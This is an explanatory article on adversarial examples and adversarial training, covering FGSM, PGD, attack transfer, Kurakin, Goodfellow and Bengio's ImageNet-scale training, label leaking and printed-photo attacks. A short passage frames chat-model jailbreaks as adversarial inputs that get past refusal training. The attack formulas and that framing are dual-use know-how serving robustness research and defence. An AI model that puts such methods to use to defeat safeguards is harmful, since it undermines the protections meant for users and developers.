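# Adversarial training from ImageNet to language models: how attacks transfer between models, and why robustness to one attack often fails against others

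## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean for them to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a person still sees a school bus but the model outputs "ostrich". The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such inputs during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. Researchers first tried this on small image models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and others have since applied versions of it to language models.

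An attacker can use a different attack from the one the developer trained against, so we need to know how well an adversarially trained model resists other attacks.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. The picture is represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A neural network combines these with its parameters (millions of adjustable numbers) to compute a probability for each possible label, and the classifier returns the most probable one.

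The loss measures how wrong that answer is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives "dog" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

During training, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of the model's error, would rise if each parameter went up slightly. The training procedure then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives one number per pixel. If that number is 3, raising the pixel by a small amount h raises the loss by about 3h; if it is −3, lowering the pixel by h does so. The attacker then changes the pixels in the directions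 that raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it many times in small steps.

### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that an attacker can use gradient optimisation to build adversarial examples.

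One group came from computer security. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Their attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score towards "harmless". It could only add keywords, because deleting them might break the file. Against a linear classifier, five to ten additions were almost always enough. They also tested an attacker who knows the type of classifier and the keywords it counts, but doesn't have the trained classifier or its training data. This attacker collects 100 files, uses the target classifier to label them, trains his own classifier on those labels, and attacks that one. The resulting files evaded the target nearly as often as files made with full access to it. The attacker's own classifier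 is called a surrogate model, meaning a model he can inspect and use to build attacks on one he can't.

The other group worked on neural networks for images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Random noise causes far fewer errors than these changes, even when the noise is much larger.

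They had expected these changes to be accidents of one particular training run, but many were not. Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and some fooled a network trained on entirely different data. To test the effect of different data, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Researchers still debate why adversarial examples exist. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the main cause is the geometry of very high-dimensional data or the architecture of neural networks.

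### What the attacker may change

"Although the right answer has not changed" is the awkward part of the definition, because a computer cannot check it. Formal definitions differ in how they deal with this. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, f for the classifier and c for the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three conditions that appear in the literature:

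- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the prediction has changed.
- f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the prediction is wrong for the altered input.
- f(x′) ≠ c(x): the prediction differs from the true label of the original.

If the classifier is usually right and the change is too small to alter the true label, the three definitions are nearly equivalent. This is why researchers restrict the attacker to small changes, which they use as a proxy for changes that leave the true label the same.

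The limit on the size of a perturbation is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon). Two common measures of size are the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of ε allows every pixel to change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. In a grey image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 255, changing every pixel by 2 gives an L2 distance of 200, and so does changing a single pixel by 200. The L-infinity distance is 2 in the first case and 200 in the second. A defence against perturbations within an L-infinity budget therefore has to handle a different set of images from a defence against perturbations within an L2 budget.

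Some papers measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so ε = 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.03, on the second. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes.

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm budget. Somebody disguising malware cares whether the program still runs, not how many bytes differ. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test and because a model that fails against even tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. However, a model that withstands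 attacks within a norm budget may still fail against attacks outside it.

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Some attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attack can also be targeted, meaning it succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen wrong label, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success.

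Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, because they consider a defence that works only while it stays secret to be weak. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as nearly worthless, since existing attacks have all been tuned on earlier defences.

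Robust accuracy, one of two standard scores, is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, it should mean correct under every change within the budget, but nobody can check every change to a picture with thousands of pixels. In practice, researchers run some attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for such defences, makes explicit that this gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under one attack and 10% under a better one with the same budget, its true robust accuracy is at most 10%, and the first attack missed many changes that fool the model.

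Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the wrong or forbidden output. For a model that makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, it equals one minus the robust accuracy, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. For other models, it depends on the denominator. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those. Robust accuracy is 20%. The success rate is 75% if one counts only the pictures the model originally got right, and 80% if one counts every wrong answer. Papers use different conventions, so two success rates are comparable only when they were counted the same way.

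### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\,\right]$$

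Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input with correct label y, D for the distribution the data come from, E for the average over the data, and L for the loss. The attacker makes a change δ, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than ε.

For each picture, the inner maximisation searches the allowed set S for the change that most raises the current model's loss, which is the same problem an attacker solves. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss on these worst cases. If S contains only "no change", the formula becomes ordinary training.

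The order of the two operations matters because the attacker chooses δ after the parameters are set. A fixed set of adversarial examples made against an earlier version of the model is therefore not enough, and training has to keep generating new ones against the current model. Szegedy and colleagues already did this on a small scale by mixing a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. Many early versions of adversarial training, including theirs, use both unaltered and altered inputs, whereas the formula above contains only altered ones.

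The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no change in S can fool the model on that input, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. The guarantee covers only changes in S, so a model that is safe against small pixel shifts may still fail on a rotated picture. It also requires the true maximum loss, which is infeasible to compute for a deep network. Training instead uses the worst change that a practical attack finds, and if that attack searches poorly, the measured loss can fall while worse changes remain undiscovered. A defence can therefore fail because the developer chose the wrong set of changes or because the search within the right set was too weak, and these problems need different remedies.

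### What changes when the input is text

A language model receives text in pieces called tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The network then processes these numbers much as an image classifier does. It outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The training loss is again cross-entropy, with the actual next token as the correct label.

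Gradients with respect to the embeddings therefore exist. But a slightly changed embedding usually no longer corresponds to any token, whereas a slightly changed pixel is still a valid pixel. Vassilev and colleagues name this discreteness as one of the main challenges for attacks on text. The other is preserving meaning. Changing one word can reverse what a sentence says, so even a small edit may change the correct answer.

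For chat models, the "right answer" to some requests is a refusal. Developers first pre-train a model on vast amounts of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on narrower data. Fine-tuning includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Refusal training uses far less data than pre-training, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the resulting worry that the model's abilities may extend to unfamiliar wordings that its refusals don't cover.

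A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It fits the general definition of an adversarial example because rewording the request doesn't change whether the model should refuse it. But there is usually no ε limiting the change, so the attacker can write anything at any length. A person or another model has to read the reply to decide whether the attack worked, so the measured success rate depends on that judge as well as on the attack.

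### Three questions behind one word

People say "transfer" of at least three different things in this field.

An adversarial example transfers when an attacker builds it on one model and it also fools another. The usual measure, as in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), is the percentage of examples made for a source model that a target model also gets wrong. The test is stricter for targeted attacks, because the target model must give the attacker's chosen label. Transfer makes black-box attacks possible with only a surrogate model.

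Robustness carries over when a model trained against one attack also resists others. Suppose a developer trains a model against FGSM, and someone then attacks it with PGD, a perturbation bounded in a different norm, or a rotation. If the model still answers correctly, its robustness has carried over, which benefits the defender rather than the attacker.

Transfer can also refer to whether a training recipe that works on images works on text. In this case, developers reuse the recipe without reusing any adversarial examples or trained models. They can keep the min-max formula, but they have to decide again what S contains, how to search it, and what the loss should reward.

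Experiments can confuse robustness carry-over with a failure of attack transfer. Suppose a tester builds adversarial examples on an ordinary model, and an adversarially trained model classifies them correctly. Its robustness may have carried over to these examples, or the examples may transfer so poorly that they would not have fooled a second undefended model either. To tell the two apart, the tester has to run the examples on that undefended model as a control, and should also attack the defended model directly.

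## How do the fast gradient sign method and its iterative versions work?

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a problem that a single formula can solve. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss near the original image as a linear function of the pixels, and finds the allowed pixel change that increases that function the most.

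### Deriving the attack

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that gᵢ belongs to pixel i. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker cannot alter L(x), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. Under an L-infinity limit, moving one pixel uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can treat each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|. The attack is therefore

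$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.

If three pixels have loss gradients of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the budget is 0.1, FGSM changes them by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The predicted rise in the loss is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. The third pixel changes as much as the first, although its gradient is only a fifth as large.

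An L2 limit caps the overall length of the change, so the attacker should change pixels most where the gradient is largest. The best step then points along the gradient. Here the gradient has length √0.30, or about 0.55, so a step of length 0.1 is roughly (0.091, −0.037, 0.018) and gains about 0.055. FGSM gains more here only because its step is longer, with an L2 length of 0.17. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The gain is ε times a norm of the gradient that depends on the attacker's limit: the sum of absolute values for an L-infinity limit, and the ordinary length for an L2 limit.

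FGSM takes one gradient computation per picture, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had run a full optimisation for each one. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but the digits stay readable because their pixels are nearly all black or white. On an ImageNet photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time.

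### Many small changes add up

The derivation is exact for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Changing each pixel by δᵢ changes the score by the sum of wᵢδᵢ, which can be as large as ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the maximum is εmn.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each pixel by ε = 0.01, choosing the directions so that the effects add up. Each pixel contributes 0.0001, and together they shift the score by 1. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most contributions would cancel and the shift would typically be about 0.01. This is why random noise does so much less harm than an attack of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error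 rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

### Is excess linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suspected extreme non-linearity. Designers favour components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, because almost linear networks are easier to train. On Goodfellow and colleagues' account, such networks would share the weakness of linear classifiers.

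"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Its main evidence is that FGSM, which is derived from a linear approximation, works. The paper also tested the attack on a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that is confident only near stored reference points. The network still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Deeper radial basis function networks proved very hard to train.

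Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument ignores the growth of the unaltered picture's score, which is also a sum over n pixels. If typical weights and pixel values stay the same as pictures get larger, that score also grows in proportion to n, so the attack's relative effect stays constant. They checked this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger pictures had about 50 times as many pixels.

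Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker can change its output only by visibly changing the shade of the right half. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary between two classes can tilt along directions in which the training pictures hardly vary, so that it passes very close to the data without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

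The dimension argument still holds in a weaker form. Developers usually start training from random weights of size about 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, which keeps scores at a similar magnitude as n grows. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in the original score, but the attacker picks the sign of each change so that nothing cancels. The effect of the attack therefore grows like n × 1/√n = √n, rather than n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that most common architectures show this growth before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, but weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

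*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) supports the original hypothesis with a proof. It covers networks with random weights and d inputs, where the input vector has length √d. The gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than √d, so the network is nearly linear over a wide region. The sizes of the output and gradient stay roughly constant as d grows, so a step whose length does not grow with d is enough to flip the output's sign. When d is 10,000, that step is on the order of 1% of the input's length. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the result to networks with more layers.

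Trained networks appear less linear than the linear explanation assumes. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at their edges, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed exactly which pieces lie on the line between a picture and its FGSM version. If the linear explanation held strictly, both ends would lie on the same piece, but the line crossed many pieces, more than a line of the same length in a random direction. A looser version of the hypothesis requires only that the pieces have similar slopes, but the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average.

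They also found that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear, with up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. Later work on larger models is consistent with this. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), robust training on ImageNet reduced a measure of departure from linearity about a hundredfold. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that training a network to be locally linear made it more robust.

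So "too linear" seems to me the wrong diagnosis for trained networks.

When the loss is linear, the attack raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient over all pixels. This increase is small if the overall slope is gentle, but with thousands of pixels, even a slight slope at each one can add up to a large increase.

One recently proposed underlying cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, which keeps interference between features small, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural data never produce. Experiments on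 small models and ResNet-18 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that superposition is at least one cause, though *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) still treats the underlying cause as an open question.

### Aiming at a chosen label

FGSM is an untargeted attack. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including several breeds of sled dog, and mistaking one breed for another is not a very interesting error. The targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label:

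$$x' = x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used two targeted, one-step versions of FGSM. The least-likely-class method targets the label to which the model gives the lowest probability, which for a photo of a dog might be "airplane". The random-class method picks the target at random. Like FGSM, each needs one gradient computation. Neither uses the true label, which matters when a developer trains a model on the resulting images.

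### Taking many small steps

The basic iterative method repeats FGSM with a smaller step and computes a fresh gradient each time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined it as

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big\}.$$

The basic iterative method clips each pixel to stay within ε of its original value and within the legal range. On the scale from 0 to 255, "Adversarial examples in the physical world" sets the step size α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 gradient computations at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16, enough to change a pixel by the full ε with a few steps to spare. The paper's iterative least-likely-class method requires the same amount of computation, but subtracts the sign of the loss gradient for the least likely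 label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues used, adds a random start. The attacker first jumps to a random point within the budget and then iterates:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big).$$

Here Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget of 8, a pixel that started at 100 and has reached 109 goes back to 108. For an L2 budget of 10, projection multiplies a change of length 12 by 10/12.

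The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times on the same picture and keep the result that is worst for the model. The number of gradient computations is the number of steps multiplied by the number of starts, so 100 steps from 20 starts take 2,000. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures (CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out isolated points with higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

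### Why small steps find worse points

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original picture, and on a curved loss that gradient goes out of date as the picture changes. Suppose there are two pixels, each of which may change by up to 1, and the rise in the loss is

$$\delta_1+0.1\,\delta_2-\delta_1\delta_2 .$$

At the start the gradient is (1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both pixels by 1. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 1.1, but the last term cancels 1 of that, so the loss rises by only 0.1.

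With steps of 0.25, the attacker first moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the gradient is (0.75, −0.15). The second pixel's gradient has changed sign, so the attacker starts lowering that pixel while still raising the first. After six steps, with clipping, the attack reaches (1, −1), where the rise is 1.9, the largest the budget allows.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured the gap on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with ordinary training. Over 1,000 pictures, the one-step least-likely-class attack reached on average only about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. The two attacks also changed the pictures in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13. (Tramèr and colleagues also devised R+FGSM, which takes a small random step before the single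 gradient step.)

Figures from Kurakin and colleagues show what this means for the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3, which is about 78% on unaltered pictures:

| Attack at ε = 16 | Gradient computations per picture | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | about 31–37% (range for ε from 2 to 32) |
| One-step least-likely class | 1 | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 20 | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 20 | 0.7% |

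Iterating and targeting an unlikely label each had little effect on their own in this experiment, but combining them removed nearly all of the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, iteration alone was enough. An undefended network that Mądry and colleagues tested at ε = 8 classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing that network only with FGSM would have overestimated its robust accuracy by a factor of at least nine.

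### Printed photographs

More steps do not always make an attack better in practice. An attacker who holds a picture up to a camera cannot control the exact pixel values that reach the model. To test whether adversarial examples survive being photographed, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered and unaltered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light. They then cropped the pictures out automatically and gave them to Inception v3, the model they had made the attacks for. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen pictures.

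| Attack at ε = 16 | Accuracy on the digital files | Accuracy on the photographs | Successful attacks undone by photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photographs of the unaltered pictures was between 71% and 80%. FGSM remained almost as effective after its images were printed and photographed, while the attack that had been strongest on the digital files became the weakest. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily.

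They also simulated an attacker who prints only pictures that the model has already misclassified with at least 80% confidence. This made FGSM more effective, and the model classified only 5.1% of the photographs correctly. But it weakened the iterative least-likely-class attack, and accuracy rose to 87.5%. The model's high confidence on the digital files may have depended on precise combinations of pixel values that were lost in printing and photographing. In a separate demonstration, printed pictures also fooled a phone app that ran a different model.

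The camera always faced the page nearly straight on, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody had tested these printed attacks at more extreme angles and distances. However, Kurakin and colleagues had not designed their attacks to survive printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the attacker computes the loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the printouts. With that change, both FGSM and PGD reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases, but the same images were weak attacks as digital files.

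## What did Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio find when they trained on attacks at ImageNet scale?

An ordinary Inception v3 loses more than half its accuracy when an attacker alters the images with a single gradient step. In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues tried to fix this by training the network on such attacks. Generating the attacks takes extra gradient computations, which matters much more on ImageNet than on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 because ordinary ImageNet training already occupies many machines. A one-step attack adds one computation per image, while the iterative attacks described above add 20 at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues trained mainly on the one-step least-likely-class method, which pushes an image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability.

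### The training procedure

Each training step went as follows:

1. Draw 32 labelled photographs from the training set.
2. Compute adversarial versions of 16 of them, using the network as it currently stands.
3. Replace those 16 photographs with their altered versions, keeping the original labels, and leave the other 16 alone.
4. Update the network's parameters once on the mixed batch.

The loss for a batch of m images, k of them altered, was

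$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{clean}} L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in\text{adv}} L(x'_i,y_i)\right)$$

with m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. The divisor is then 16 + 4.8 = 20.8, so the altered images carry about 23% of the total weight although they make up half the batch.

Kurakin and colleagues found it important to mix altered and unaltered images in the same batch. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network using their mean and spread over the current batch. Separate batches would probably have given the two kinds of image different scalings during training, whereas the network applies the same fixed scaling to all images at test time.

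They also drew ε at random for each image, because a network trained with one fixed ε resisted only attacks of that size. They took absolute values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at 16 on either side, so about seven in ten were below 8. Kurakin and colleagues chose the same limit of 16 in "Adversarial examples in the physical world" because people see such changes as faint noise, if they see them at all.

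Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained on 50 machines, each with its own batch of 32, for about 150,000 iterations, or about 240 million images. Tramèr and colleagues count this as 187 passes over the training set. The first 10,000 iterations used only unaltered images so that the team could start many experiments from the same partly trained network. Waiting longer before adding attacks lowered accuracy against the larger perturbations by up to 4 percentage points.

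Altering only a few images per batch produced most of the gain in accuracy under attack. With four altered images in each batch of 32, accuracy under attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.7% to 65.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. With 16 altered images, accuracy under attack reached 75.4%. Altering all 32 added only 0.4 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.6% to 76.3%.

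### Results against one-step attacks

The main test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the same one-step least-likely-class attack as in training.

| Training | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap in accuracy between attacked and unaltered images, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.8 points. Earlier experiments on smaller datasets, including some on text, had found that it improved accuracy on unaltered inputs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. This helps when labelled data are scarce, but ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their own training images,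 so making the data harder to fit did not help them.

The accuracies in the table should have been a warning that the attack at ε = 8 was missing changes that would have fooled the trained network. The network's accuracy rises from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8, which is more than sampling error would explain with 50,000 images. But a budget of 8 permits every change that a budget of 2 permits, so accuracy under the worst possible change cannot rise as the budget grows.

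Kurakin and colleagues also compared several one-step attacks as training material, stopping after 90,000 iterations. They tested these networks with FGSM:

| Images used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| Random noise (+ε or −ε per pixel) | 76.5% | 35.0% |
| FGSM using the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| One step towards maximum uncertainty | 76.4% | 59.5% |
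| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| FGSM using the true label | 74.9% | 85.3% |

Training on one-step attacks that target the least likely class gave strong protection against FGSM, so robustness did carry over between these one-step attacks. But training on FGSM with the predicted label gained only 3 points, and random noise did not help. These results don't support the paper's claim that training on any single one-step method is enough to resist all of them.

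Another method replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, scaled to an L2 length of ε. The network trained on it scored 26.4% under the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 8, about the same as an undefended network, probably because the changes were tiny. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, and changing every value by 8 gives an L2 length of about 4,100, whereas this method's changes had a length of only 8.

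### Label leaking

The apparent best result, in the last row of the table, is an artefact. The network scored about 10 points higher on images under attack than on unaltered ones, so the attack wasn't working as an attack. The gap was larger in the full-length runs, where accuracy was 88.7% on FGSM images at ε = 8 and 76.6% on unaltered images.

Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for the true label, so the pattern of +ε and −ε that it adds to the picture depends on that label. During training the network sees millions of pictures altered by this one simple rule, so it can learn which patterns go with which labels and classify a picture partly by the added pattern.

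They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies the same image after an attack that did not. Suppose the network correctly labels a picture of a dog after an FGSM attack computed from the label "dog", but calls it a cat after a one-step attack computed without that label. The network then probably got the first answer from the perturbation.

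Label leaking vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it was iterative, presumably because many small steps produce less predictable patterns. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also found leaking in Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier adversarially trained MNIST network, but it affected at most 79 labels out of 10,000. The network made far more errors than that under attack, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

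In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation directly by training networks on FGSM images from CIFAR-10. One network, trained with a budget of 8/255, reached 99.3% accuracy on FGSM images and 75.9% on unaltered ones, but only 0.1% under PGD. They then gave each picture a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation from that label. With ten classes, a network that classified the object in the picture should return the random label at most 10% of the time. The first network returned it up to about 40% of the time, and a network trained with a budget of 16/255 did so more than 90% of the time, so the answers depended largely on the perturbation rather than the picture.

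He and colleagues also traced much of this to a single channel in the network's first layer. Removing that channel cut the network's accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images.

These CIFAR-10 networks are a more extreme case than the ImageNet one because they had undergone catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against iterative attacks suddenly falls to about zero during one-step training. Pan (2026) was still investigating the mechanism ten years after the ImageNet experiments, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. But the parallel with label leaking is close. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the perturbations from such networks contain a pattern shared by all images of a class.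 They compare it to a backdoor trigger, a mark that an attacker plants in training data so that the trained model responds to it with a chosen label.

As a remedy, Kurakin and colleagues propose keeping the true label out of the attack. For testing, they recommend computing FGSM from the network's own top prediction. For training, they recommend the least-likely-class or random-class method, because training on attacks computed from the predicted label helped very little.

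Label leaking may occur even when the attack doesn't use the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it with such attacks and treats it as a natural result of one-step training. In its explanation, gradients at different versions of an image were slightly negatively correlated for some small perturbation budgets, so a step meant to raise the loss can lower it. On this account, one-step training makes the attack's gradient point the wrong way, and the network need not extract a label from the perturbation. The random-label experiment shows that networks can extract labels from perturbations, but it doesn't rule out that both things happen.

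### Results against iterative attacks

The network trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack had almost no resistance to the iterative version of the same attack.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative least-likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
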